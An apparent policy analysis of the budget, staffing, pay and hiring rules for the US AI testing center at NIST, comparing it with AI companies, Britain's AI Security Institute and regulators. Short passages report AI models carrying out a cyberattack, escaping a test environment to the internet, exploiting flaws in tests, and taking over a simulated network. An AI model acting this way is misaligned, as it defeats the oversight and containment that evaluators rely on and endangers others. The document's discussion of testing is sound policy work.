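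Some of IFP's choices keep the estimate down. It assigns few people to general tests of AI ability because companies already do these well. It also calls its staffing for backdoor research conservative, since backdoors are an unsolved problem that could occupy many more people.

The estimate is also becoming outdated. IFP wrote it after the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, but the tasks it costed date from June and July 2025, so it excludes any work the center might do for the classified cyber testing that Trump ordered in June 2026.

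The models have also become harder to test safely. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools, as FedScoop reported. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet, according to a letter to Lutnick from Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat. Testing such models requires better-isolated computers and closer supervision. What models can do may also change so quickly that tests become obsolete sooner than IFP expects. The 70 people who build tests and standards would then have to keep doing that work, and the center would need to hire other people for new priorities.

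### Other estimates

The America First Policy Institute recommends an annual budget of $50 million to $100 million for the center, which would support about 110 to 219 people at IFP's full cost per employee. The institute justifies the budget by citing the center's long list of missions and the larger budgets of similar institutes abroad, rather than by costing each duty.

Representative Obernolte's figure of nearly $100 million is at the top of this range. The draft Great American AI Act would also authorize $100 million for the center, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. IFP, the America First Policy Institute and Obernolte all want at least five times the center's current appropriation. Such an increase has support among people with different politics, but only IFP has published a calculation behind its number.

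The $20 million in Obernolte's other bill, H.R. 9363, is a poor guide to what the center needs because, Transformer reports, a House procedural rule capped the bill's funding at that amount. It would pay for about 44 people at $456,000 each. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with that money the center could do roughly what it already does, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

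### Arguments for a smaller center

The government could narrow the center's duties. If the center only built and ran tests and wrote standards, and left industry outreach, diplomacy and recruitment programs to others, IFP's remaining two groups of tasks would cost $38.3 million for 109 people, or about $62 million with the usual additions. The limited center would do even less, but its $26 million cost is still more than twice the present appropriation. Cutting duties could therefore save tens of millions of dollars compared with the full plan, but $10 million would still not be enough.

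Narrowing the duties would also be politically difficult. The America First Policy Institute complains that the center lacks a focused mission but wants it to help other agencies adopt AI agents, act as industry's "front door" to government and write quarterly reports on international competition.

Other agencies could take over part of the work. The NSA has more expertise in hacking than the center could build, and Trump has given it a leading role in classified cyber testing. IFP assumes that the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security will help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so its estimate already includes some of these savings.

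However, a classified process cannot replace all of the center's work. Senator Budd argued that the center's public findings help outside researchers and companies, citing its work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A business deciding whether to use such a model cannot consult a classified NSA assessment. Moving work to another agency also moves the cost to that agency's budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new laboratory at the Commerce Department, which could take over research from the center but would likewise need its own money.

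Automation could reduce the total further. Evaluators now spend much of their time reading model output, and AI systems could do much of that reading, which IFP's method does not account for. If AI halved the staff needed to run evaluations and monitor progress, the full center would cost about $73 million. If it also halved the staff needed to build tests and write standards, the cost would fall to about $53 million.

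Some of that saving would pay to run the AI systems that read transcripts. The center would still need people to check those systems' judgments, especially if it used a company's model to grade that company's other products. Models can also exploit flaws in a test, as the center discussed in "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations," a post on NIST's website. Still, automation is a good reason not to treat 184 employees as a fixed requirement.

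The last objection is that a lack of money may not be what limits the center. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department blocked them in 2026, but that its evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision. More testers would not have changed who made that decision. Khanna's letter is also about the lack of a permanent director and limits on publication, not the budget.

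The restrictions on publication also weaken NIST's case for its 2027 request, because its only performance measure for the expansion was the number of published testing reports. The expansion works out to $4 million for each of the four extra reports in the first year, though the money would also pay for other work. If the White House keeps most results private, the extra staff may still help the government, but the public will have little evidence of what they do.

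Hiring is a more practical limit. The center would have to add 159 people to go from about 25 employees to 184. At the rate of 34 new positions a year in NIST's request, that would take almost five years, even if nobody left. NIST's AI program left part of its fiscal 2025 appropriation uncommitted, so if the center's budget suddenly rose to $84 million, it would probably leave a good deal of money unspent. A budget that grew in steps, starting near the $27 million request, would fit the hiring better. Computing could grow faster than the staff, but the center would still need enough people to design the tests and interpret the results.

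## Comparison with AI companies, Britain's institute and other US regulators

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best comparison for the center because it does nearly the same job. Advocates of a larger center often point to better-funded bodies, but comparisons with AI companies and regulators can mislead because the center doesn't build and sell models, as companies do, or enforce laws, as regulators do.

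### AI companies

Anthropic's finances are unusually easy to see because in October 2026 it filed a Form S-1, which a company must submit before selling shares to the US public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent that amount in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts the second-quarter figure at $5.6 billion, or about $62 million a day. At that rate, the center's $10 million for a year would pay for just under four hours of Anthropic's computing.

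Anthropic has also signed seven contracts for future capacity, worth $630 billion by Tully's count, and must pay about 70 percent of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. These sums cover several years, so they aren't comparable to a yearly budget. A fairer figure is the company's bill from one supplier, SpaceX, which Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports could reach $3.1 billion a month. One month at that rate would exceed NIST's entire budget for fiscal 2026.

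Anthropic probably had between 5,000 and 5,700 employees in autumn 2026, based on Fried's figure of $6.6 million in revenue per employee over twelve months. Anthropic took in about $33.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and its revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was presumably no higher than the next quarter's $4.7 billion. Dividing the nine-month total, with and without that $4.7 billion, by $6.6 million gives the range. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026), a weaker source, put the number at roughly 5,000 in June. The center has 20 to 30 staff, or about one for every 200 at Anthropic.

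OpenAI's figures are less official. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron made the company's audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. They show costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. Google DeepMind is even harder to compare because its owner, Alphabet, does not report the unit's staff or spending separately.

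The companies spend most of this money on training new models and running existing ones for millions of customers, rather than on testing. The center trains no frontier models and serves no customers, so it would not need billions of dollars even if Congress gave it every duty its supporters want.

The size of the companies' safety teams would be a more useful comparison, but none of the three publishes a regular count. Any count would depend on whether it included security engineers, staff who block misuse, and researchers who study how models work. In one of the few public estimates, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said in 2024 that departures had reduced the company's staff working on the long-term safety of very capable AI from about 30 to about 16. That estimate is old and leaves out OpenAI's other safety teams, but it suggests that the center is not necessarily tiny compared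 with a single specialized group inside a company.

Even good company testers cannot simply replace government ones. IFP sees value in the center independently repeating and reviewing the companies' general tests of AI ability. It also argues that companies keep much of their knowledge of frontier AI secret for competitive reasons, and that policymakers get infrequent briefings because the government has too few experts.

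The companies' wealth affects the center more directly through hiring. Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. EconoTimes lists hiring and retaining staff among the possible uses of the money, and the center would want some of the same people.

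### What one researcher's AI use costs

Researchers at AI companies now hand much of their work to AI agents, which write code, run experiments and monitor training runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) puts the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. IFP estimates that one federal specialist costs about $351,000 a year, so the median OpenAI researcher's AI use would cost about 1.7 times as much as employing the specialist.

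An outside customer would pay the list price, but OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower. If that cost is less than 59 percent of the list price, which is quite possible, the AI costs OpenAI less than the specialist costs the government. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was about twice its computing costs, and if the same ratio held for OpenAI's agents, the $600,000 would fall to about $290,000.

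The list price is a better guide to the center's costs, however, because the center would have to buy the service unless a developer offered free access or a discount. If 25 employees used AI as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher, the AI bill alone would be $15 million a year, or one and a half times the center's appropriation.

The example also suggests that IFP's computing allowance may be too low. In its plan for a full center, IFP budgets $5.7 million a year for computing for about 184 people, or roughly $124 per person per working day. OpenAI's median researcher uses 19 times as much, and IFP's allowance also has to cover running the models under test.

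A tester may need less than a researcher who is trying to build a better model. Agents also seem better at some tasks than others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed about 75 percent of those that involved writing complex code for running models. Checking a training run is fairly similar to checking a test run, so the center could probably benefit from such tools. But OpenAI was measuring its own products on its own work, so the center would need to try them on its own tasks before budgeting around them.

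Any fixed allowance would also become outdated quickly. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using a little over $600 worth of AI a day, according to Fortune (2026), so the November figure was about four times as high. Emberson found a similar pace of growth in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. One person working at that rate for 250 working days a year would use $5.75 million worth of AI, more than half of the center's appropriation.

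### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like the center, it tests models before and after release and depends on the cooperation of the companies that make them. The institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. The center's appropriation is about one-eighth of that budget, according to ABC News, and its entire staff is perhaps a quarter the size of the institute's technical staff.

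The British institute has about five times as much money as the center if the center's budget includes its share of the federal technology loan, as in IFP's total of $15 million. The ratio would fall to about three if Congress approved the $27 million request for fiscal 2027.

The eightfold difference in budgets probably overstates the difference in money for testing, because some of the British money pays for work outside the center's main duties. The institute studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, how AI could influence people's views, and how society could become more resilient to AI risks. It also has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. The center writes guidelines and represents American interests abroad, and it can call on the NSA and the national laboratories for specialist help.

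In 2025 the institute advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year. The top of that range is close to the maximum on the standard US federal pay scale in Washington, so higher salaries do not explain the institute's size. But British technology companies generally pay less than those in San Francisco, which makes a government salary easier to accept in London. The institute has also recruited leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British intelligence agency GCHQ. It says it has long-term funding commitments, while the center has to wait for Congress to fund it each year.

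The institute has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion, so it can run large experiments without buying all the computing time from its own funds. Other researchers also use these computers, so adding their value to the institute's yearly budget would be a mistake.

Companies also contribute money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced £5.6 million from OpenAI, and support from Microsoft and others, for the institute's Alignment Project. The project funds research on keeping advanced AI under control, and the new pledges brought its total to more than £27 million. This money lets the institute support far more research than its own staff could do. But the institute is also taking research money from a company whose models it tests, the same conflict of interest that a NIST foundation would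 face.

The institute's budget pays for tests like the one it ran on OpenAI's models, for which it built a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, its report of December 1, 2026, describes how both models broke into and took over the network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute switched off the models' safeguards so that refusals would not hide what they could do.

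Nobody was defending the network during the test, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, so the result does not show that the models could take over any well-run company. But the institute had made the network much harder than the small, weakly defended one that a model first beat in April, so it could measure how far abilities had advanced in eight months. The older test could only have shown that the newest models passed.

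GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in the test was $168 per attempt, so the center could repeat such an attempt about 2,000 times for the cost of one federal specialist. Most of the expense is probably in the preparation, since security engineers have to design a realistic network, check that it works and replace it once models can beat it. The setup mistake shows that this is hard even for a relatively well-staffed institute.

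The United States could rely on some of this work instead of repeating it. The British institute publishes many of its results and gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. But Britain decides what its institute tests and when, and the US government has questions of its own, such as whether a Chinese model is safe to use in American infrastructure. A second team can also catch the first team's mistakes. The center can save money by using British tools, but it still needs people who can run the tests and question the results.

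### Regulators of cars, nuclear power and drugs

ABC News contrasts the center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear plants, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. The table gives rounded fiscal 2024 figures for the three regulators, from before the 2025 workforce cuts, and the latest figures for the two testing bodies.

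| Body | Yearly funding | Staff | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The center | $10M | 20–30 | Taxpayers |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | £66M | More than 100 technical, plus others | Mainly taxpayers |
| NHTSA | About $220M for vehicle safety | 700–800 in the whole agency | Taxpayers |
| NRC | About $940M | About 2,800 | Mainly industry |
| FDA | About $7B for all products | About 19,000 | Taxpayers and industry, nearly equally |

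Of the three, NHTSA is the most like the center. It does not approve new cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency buys and tests some of them. Its vehicle-safety work gets about 22 times as much money as the center, partly because NHTSA also writes binding rules, investigates defects and can order recalls. It also deals with hundreds of car models and many millions of vehicles already on the road, while only a handful of companies make frontier AI models.

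The comparison with the NRC is much less fair, because its inspectors work full time at nuclear plants and its engineers may spend years on one license application. The United States had 94 operating power reactors in 2024, so the NRC's budget came to about $10 million per reactor, about as much as the government spends on the whole center. Part of that budget, however, went to overseeing nuclear waste, fuel plants and medical uses of radiation. The NRC's budget shows how much the country will pay to control a hazard once Congress has decided to license it, but Congress has not decided to license AI.

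The FDA's total is also misleading because the agency regulates food, medical devices, cosmetics and tobacco, and only about a third of its budget goes to human drugs. Drug companies also run and pay for the clinical trials, and the FDA mostly reviews the evidence they send. The center often has to produce the evidence as well as review it, so it may need more testers per product than a drug regulator does, even though it needs far fewer lawyers and inspectors.

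### Paying for testing with industry fees

The NRC and the FDA can afford large staffs partly because the companies they regulate pay for those staffs. The law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from the industry, except for activities that Congress excludes. It charges companies more than $300 for each hour its staff spend on their applications and inspections, plus a yearly fee of more than $5 million for each operating reactor.

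A 1992 law created the FDA's drug fees. A company that applied to sell a new drug in fiscal 2025 generally paid about $4.3 million if the application needed clinical data. Companies also pay yearly fees for drugs already on the market. Fees cover about two-thirds of the cost of the agency's work on human drugs. The FDA negotiates the program with industry every five years and agrees to targets for how quickly it reviews applications in return for the fees.

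A similar fee could easily pay for the center. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate, IFP's $84 million for a full center would be about an eighth of one percent of the company's yearly revenue. OpenAI might not object to a fee, since it has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, ABC News reports. NIST has some experience with fees, because it charges laboratories for calibrating their instruments.

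The main obstacle to charging fees is that testing is voluntary. A drug company pays the FDA because it cannot sell a new medicine without approval, but an AI company can release a model without going to the center. A charge for each test would give companies a reason to avoid testing. Congress could instead require every large developer to pay, whether or not it submitted a model, but it would have to define "large developer". It would also have trouble collecting from foreign developers, whose open-weight models the center still has to test.

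Fees would not free the center from the yearly budget process. The NRC and the FDA both collect fees, but Congress still sets how much they may spend through spending laws. If Congress kept the center's $10 million ceiling, fee income could replace taxpayers' money without funding any additional testers.

Relying on company fees could also weaken the center's independence. The drug industry has hundreds of companies, but if five AI developers shared the center's costs equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget. Performance targets can also create pressure. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their analysis. A law that set the fee by formula and gave companies no say over test schedules or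 published results would reduce these risks.

### What a testing center needs

A testing center generally needs far less money and staff than a developer or a licensing regulator, just as a crash-test laboratory does not have to be as big as a car factory. One demanding test of one of OpenAI's strongest models cost only $168 to run. Anthropic's computing bill and the NRC's headcount are therefore poor arguments for any particular budget. They show only that the companies and the government could afford a larger center.

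The objection doesn't apply to the comparison with Britain, because the British institute is also a testing center. It has at least three times as many technical staff as the center has staff in total. The institute's wider research program and the help the center gets from other agencies explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

Early access to a new model under Trump's June 2026 order lasts up to 30 days, or about 21 working days. If the center had 25 people and took part, it could devote at most about 525 working days of staff time to that model, and only if everyone stopped all other work. If two companies submitted models in the same month, it would have half as much time for each. Britain's institute would have about 2,100 working days in the same period from its technical staff alone.

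The center's testers have to examine systems that OpenAI's researchers built with $2,400 of AI per person per day. The center does not need OpenAI's total computing power, but testers who each had much less AI to use than those researchers would write new tests more slowly and could check fewer of the results. They might also underestimate a model's abilities, because some appear only after many attempts or long runs.

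Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure almost quadrupled in a year, while the center's appropriation stayed at $10 million for three years. The center does not need to quadruple its budget to keep up, because a model that cost four times as much to train does not take four times as many people to test. But newer models can work on their own for longer and do more kinds of work, so the same staff has more to test in each one.

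## Hiring rules and federal pay

A larger budget would help the center only if NIST could use it to hire staff, which federal personnel law makes harder than it is at a company. NIST can combine several hiring authorities and pay rules for one job. For example, it can select a researcher through direct hire, pay her under its own pay system and appoint her for a fixed term.

Most of the pay ceilings come from the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for cabinet secretaries and other top officials. In 2026, its top four levels are $253,100, $228,000, $209,600 and $197,200. The General Schedule stops at the fourth level, $197,200. The table gives the highest basic salary under each route, without bonuses.

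| Route | Legal basis | Top basic pay, 2026 | Length of service | Cap on numbers | Known use by the center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive hiring | Title 5, U.S. Code, chapter 33 | $197,200 | Permanent or fixed term | None | None known in recent vacancies |
| Direct hire | 5 U.S.C. 3304; NIST's own pay-system rules | $197,200 | Permanent or fixed term | None | Its usual route |
| Schedule A (excepted service) | 5 CFR part 213 | Usually $197,200 | Varies; one or two years in the Tech Force | Varies | None known |
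| NIST pay bands | 1986 law, extended indefinitely in 1996 | $197,200 | No limit | None | Its usual pay system |
| Senior posts (ST and SL) | 5 U.S.C. 3104, 5108 and 5376 | $209,600 or $228,000 | Usually permanent | Set for each agency | None known |
| Critical technical experts | 15 U.S.C. 275 | About $292,000 | No limit in the law | 15 across NIST | None known |
| Critical position pay | 5 U.S.C. 5377 | $253,100, or more with the president's approval | While the approval lasts | 800 across the government | None known |
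| Term appointment | 5 CFR part 316 | Depends on the pay system | Usually up to four years | None | Yes |
| Loan from a university, nonprofit or state | Intergovernmental Personnel Act | No single ceiling | Two years, plus two more | None | None known |
| Detail from another agency | Mainly the Economy Act | Home agency's salary | Temporary, often renewable | None | None known |

### The ordinary competitive route

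Most federal civilian jobs are in the competitive service, where agencies must open jobs to the public and choose on merit. A manager and the personnel office first write a job description and assign it an occupation and a grade, which determine the pay range. They advertise the job on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site. Personnel staff then check who meets the minimum qualifications and either score the applicants or sort them into quality groups. Veterans who qualify for preference go ahead of others in the same group.

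The manager interviews people from the resulting list and needs approval to pass over a veteran with hiring preference. The chosen candidate receives a tentative offer and goes through background checks before getting a final offer. The whole process takes about 100 days, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the Institute for Law and AI.

The rules exist to stop officials from giving jobs to friends and political allies, which is a concern at an office whose findings could help or hurt particular companies. But the personnel staff who sort the applications may know little about machine learning, so they may not recognize a strong researcher's résumé. In December 2025, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Jay Obernolte and their Senate partners introduced the AI Talent Act, which would help federal hiring teams assess AI skills. Jacobs argued that the private sector "can hire faster and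 pay more" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2025).

### Direct hire

The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can let agencies with a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need hire without ranking applicants or applying veterans' preference. In April 2019, NIST got a broader version of this authority for scientific and engineering jobs in the upper part of its pay system (Executive Gov, 2019).

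The center routinely recruits through direct hire. NIST used it to look for a machine-learning specialist for the center's Frontier Assessment team, which tests American and foreign models. NIST still had to advertise the job, check that applicants met the minimum qualifications, and give priority to well-qualified displaced federal employees. But the manager could consider everyone who met the minimum, instead of only the people near the top of a ranked list.

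Minimum qualifications can still exclude skilled candidates. For the machine-learning job, NIST required a year of relevant experience at a specified level and did not accept education as a substitute. For a job testing AI models' hacking abilities, it required a degree in computer science, or another degree with at least 30 semester hours in mathematics, statistics and computer science. A self-taught hacker with a long record of finding serious software flaws would not qualify. The requirements differ because NIST classified the first job as an IT specialist position and the second as a computer scientist position, and only the latter occupation requires a degree.

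### NIST's pay bands

In 1986 Congress ordered NIST and OPM to design an alternative pay system, and ten years later it extended that system indefinitely, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Hiring critical technical experts* (2024). The General Schedule has 15 grades of ten steps each, and employees move up the steps largely by staying in the job. NIST groups the grades into five broad bands. Its managers have more freedom to choose a starting salary within a band, and later raises depend on performance.

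The center's specialist jobs are mostly in the top two bands. FreshGovJobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* lists a salary of $121,785 to $197,200 for a job that closed to applicants in February 2026. NIST can therefore pay a talented young researcher well from the start, but the pay ceiling is the same as under the General Schedule.

The pay ceiling is the same in San Francisco, where the center has an office close to the AI companies. In December 2025, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed a salary of $120,579 to $195,200, then the maximum, for a research scientist in either city. Federal salaries normally rise with local labor costs, but the ceiling prevents this for the most senior staff.

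### Schedule A

Some federal jobs are in the excepted service, outside the normal competitive rules. Schedule A lists those for which OPM considers the usual examination impractical. An agency can fill them without rating and ranking the applicants, so in theory it can make an offer within weeks. OPM chose Schedule A for the Tech Force, a recruitment program it announced in December 2025.

Schedule A fellowships are less useful for keeping people, because fellows who want a permanent job in the competitive service usually have to compete for it with the public. LawAI suggests that the president give Tech Force fellows who complete their service "non-competitive eligibility," which would let agencies hire them without another competition. Former Peace Corps volunteers already have this status.

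### Ways to pay senior experts more

IFP recommends two kinds of appointment for the center's senior researchers and team leaders, who would expect more than the ordinary maximum pay. One is in the excepted service, where some special authorities allow higher salaries. The other is a senior post outside the General Schedule, either Scientific and Professional (ST), for outstanding researchers, or Senior Level (SL), for other high-level experts whose main job is not management. These senior posts pay up to $209,600, or $228,000 if OPM has certified the agency's system for judging performance. OPM limits how many each agency may have, so the center might have to take one from another part of NIST.

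A law that IFP does not mention allows considerably higher pay. In 2022, Congress let the Secretary of Commerce appoint up to 15 scientific, engineering and professional staff at NIST without following the usual rules on appointment and pay. Their pay is capped at the vice president's official salary, about $292,000 in 2026. The 15 places are for all of NIST, so the center has to compete for them with researchers in fields such as quantum computing. No public record shows how many NIST has used.

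This authority expires on August 9, 2027. The Senate's authorizing bill, S. 3952, would extend it to December 30, 2035, and double the limit to 30 people, according to the text published by Congress. The bill was still in committee in late August 2026, according to the legislation-tracking website Modern Action.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the Secretary appoint 15 experts at the center under the same pay ceiling, in addition to NIST's existing 15. Two days after the date on that text, Obernolte (2026), in *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, proposed removing the limit. The bill would also require a yearly report on gaps in the center's staff. The bill's provisions would expire after five years, so this hiring power would also be temporary.

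Congress lets the Energy Department appoint more people, up to 60, under a similar law, the U.S. Code's *Special hiring authority for scientific, engineering, and project management personnel*. Their basic pay can reach only $228,000, but the department can add other payments.

Critical position pay raises the salary for a job without changing how the agency fills it. The agency has to convince OPM that the job needs extremely high expertise, that it is critical to an important mission and that the agency cannot fill it at the normal salary. After consulting the White House budget office, OPM can allow a salary of up to $253,100, and the president can approve more. The whole government can have at most 800 of these positions. The procedure may suit hiring a single chief scientist, but it would be cumbersome for recruiting a team.

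NIST can also pay recruitment bonuses. Under the general federal rules, a bonus can equal 25 percent of basic pay for each year the new employee promises to stay, for up to four years. Someone earning the center's ordinary maximum salary could receive about $246,500 a year with the bonus, just below the usual limit on total federal pay. A bonus is probably the simplest way to improve an offer, although the money has to come from the center's budget.

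### Fixed terms and borrowed staff

An agency that does not need someone permanently can use a term appointment, which usually lasts more than one year and up to four. NIST reserved the right to extend both the machine-learning and the cyber appointments to four years without a new competition. A fixed term makes it easier for the center to change its mix of skills as AI changes. The employee has less job security and gets little from the federal pension, which takes five years of service to earn.

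The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centers and some nonprofits. Borrowed experts can stay on their employer's payroll, and the two organizations agree on who pays. The center could therefore bring in a professor on a university salary higher than NIST could offer. For-profit companies are not eligible, so the center could not borrow a researcher from Anthropic or OpenAI this way.

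Staff detailed from other federal agencies can provide skills that AI companies rarely have, such as knowledge of nuclear weapons or foreign intelligence services. IFP suggests that agencies lend staff to the center without reimbursement. However, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, ruled in 1985 that an agency generally cannot do this unless the work also serves the lending agency's mission or costs it almost nothing. An Energy Department chemist who helped the center test a model for chemical-weapons risks would probably meet that condition, but a general software engineer might not.

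Guest researchers are another option, but their pay can be low. NIST offered $80,000 for a one-year, renewable post as an associate researcher in another of its AI groups, about a third less than the lowest salary for the center's Frontier Assessment job. The associate would work alongside NIST's staff but would not be a federal employee. The center's Applied Systems team, which studies how AI performs in real use, also takes part in a National Academies program that places researchers at federal laboratories.

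S. 3952 would put more controls on outside help. Fellows, contractors and others who are not federal employees would have to certify that they will not do work reserved for government officials, such as making policy decisions. Each agency's inspector general would also report annually on who pays these workers. These requirements would be a sensible check if AI companies or their donors began to finance fellows at the center, though they would add paperwork for even a short project.

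### From advertisement to first day

In early 2026, NIST advertised a Frontier Assessment job at the center. The center requires all its employees to be US citizens, which excludes many AI researchers who live and work in the United States, including permanent residents.

NIST reads only the first two pages of a résumé, so applicants have to fit their experience into that space. They can also answer four unscored essay questions, but they must certify that they wrote the answers without AI. NIST kept its December 2025 vacancy open for 25 days, so applicants may wait that long before anyone reviews their applications.

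Personnel staff might then need two weeks to check her qualifications, and the team three weeks to interview candidates and choose one. A drug test, the first background checks and her notice period at OpenAI could take another month. On those assumptions, she would start about 90 days after the advertisement appeared. Direct hire would save her only a little time, because it removes the ranking of applicants but keeps most of the other steps.

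Hiring for a job with access to classified information could take much longer. LawAI says a security clearance usually takes two to six months or more, so a new hire might start four to eight months after the job is advertised. The government can shorten the wait with an interim clearance, which lets someone begin work before investigators finish. LawAI argues that agencies use interim clearances too little, perhaps because they overestimate how often the final clearance will be denied.

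For its cyber job, NIST avoided the wait for a security clearance by accepting only people who already held a TS/SCI clearance, which gives access to top-secret information and especially sensitive intelligence. The requirement probably brings in people who know how the military and intelligence agencies carry out cyberattacks, but it rules out most researchers at AI companies, including some who know much more about the models.

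The researcher's first year may be a trial period. She would lose her job at the end of it unless NIST certified in writing that keeping her advanced the public interest. The center could therefore lose a good employee because a manager was busy or absent and didn't act. Many candidates will also remember that the administration targeted staff on probation in 2025.

### Company shares and conflicts of interest

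The researcher's shares in OpenAI may be a bigger problem than her salary. A criminal law bars federal employees from working on a particular matter that would affect their financial interests, unless an exemption or waiver applies. Another bars outside employers from adding to their government pay. She would have to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and again every year.

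If OpenAI were still private, she could not rely on the exemption for small holdings, which covers publicly traded shares, generally up to $15,000 in a matter that involves specific companies. She might also have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. An employee whom the government requires to sell can often postpone the capital-gains tax by reinvesting in approved assets, such as diversified funds.

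If she kept the shares, NIST would have to exclude her from tests of OpenAI's models. It might have to exclude her from tests of rival models too, since a report that a competitor's product was dangerous could raise the value of her stake. In March 2026, the center had cooperation agreements with only three frontier companies, so these restrictions could remove much of the work NIST hired her to do. Even if she sold all the shares, she would normally need permission under ethics rules during her first year to work on a matter involving OpenAI.

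Technology companies often hand over shares gradually over several years, and an employee who leaves may lose those she has not yet earned. OPM expects Tech Force fellows to keep such awards, but LawAI notes that companies and ethics offices may have to examine each case separately, and that the answer can change as a fellow's projects change. A candidate might therefore have to accept the job before knowing whether she can keep her unearned shares.

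These rules are inconvenient, but the center needs them. Its reports can affect companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a tester with a large stake in one of those companies would have a strong reason to skew the results. A faster ethics review that gave candidates a written answer before they resigned from their old jobs would solve part of the problem without weakening the rules.

### The pay gap

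In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on severe risks from its models, at $555,000 a year plus shares. That salary is 2.8 times the center's ordinary maximum and 1.9 times the most that NIST could pay a critical technical expert. The job is senior, so the salary is not a fair comparison for most of the center's staff. But an OpenAI researcher paid just over a third as much would match the center's ordinary maximum, before counting any shares.

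AI companies also give employees shares, and the government cannot offer anything similar. The shares widen the pay gap by an amount that is hard to estimate, because a researcher who joined a company early may have a stake worth far more than her salary, while one who joins later may gain little or nothing.

Higher federal salary ceilings would narrow the pay gap but not close it. Raising 15 people at NIST from $197,200 to about $292,000 would cost an extra $1.4 million a year, a seventh of the center's appropriation. The center's new top salary would still be little more than half of OpenAI's figure.

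The center also pays most people less than the legal maximum. The average salary NIST planned for the 34 new positions is roughly $52,000 below that maximum. With more money, NIST could therefore raise many of its salary offers without a change in the law.

### Recruitment drives

The Biden administration's "AI talent surge" began with an executive order in October 2023. Agencies hired about 250 people in the first year, by LawAI's count. According to GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), OPM supported the effort with hiring and pay guidance and a pooled recruitment, in which several agencies share one set of applicants. The 250 hires were spread across the government, so the total gives little idea of how much the surge helped the center.

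The Trump administration's Tech Force is four times as large on paper. OPM announced it on December 15, 2025, at the end of a year in which more than 300,000 employees had left the government, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). The program aimed to recruit about 1,000 people a year for terms of one or two years. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that recruits could expect to earn $150,000 to $200,000 and would not need a degree or minimum work experience.

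The pay is close to what the center already offers, so the program's main advantage is that OPM finds and assesses the candidates. Agencies still have to hire and pay for the fellows (ClearanceJobs, 2026), so a fellow at the center would be paid from the same $10 million as other employees.

The program is also a poor match for much of the center's work. It is mostly for people early in their careers, and most of its projects involve modernizing the government's software and helping agencies adopt AI. LawAI argues that OPM should add AI evaluation to the program's projects, partly because national security work might attract better candidates. The experienced managers OPM wants to recruit from its partner companies would be more useful to the center. But those companies include Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, so these managers are also the most likely to have difficult conflicts of interest.

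OPM wanted a pilot group to start in spring 2026 and the first full group by September. The number of people hired could fall well short of the 1,000 target, as the record of an older program suggests. Under the Presidential Management Fellows program, which the government ended in 2025, OPM chose finalists and left the agencies to hire them. Over the program's last ten years, an average of half the finalists never got a federal job. LawAI blames slow hiring and an $8,000 fee that agencies had to pay OPM for each finalist they hired.

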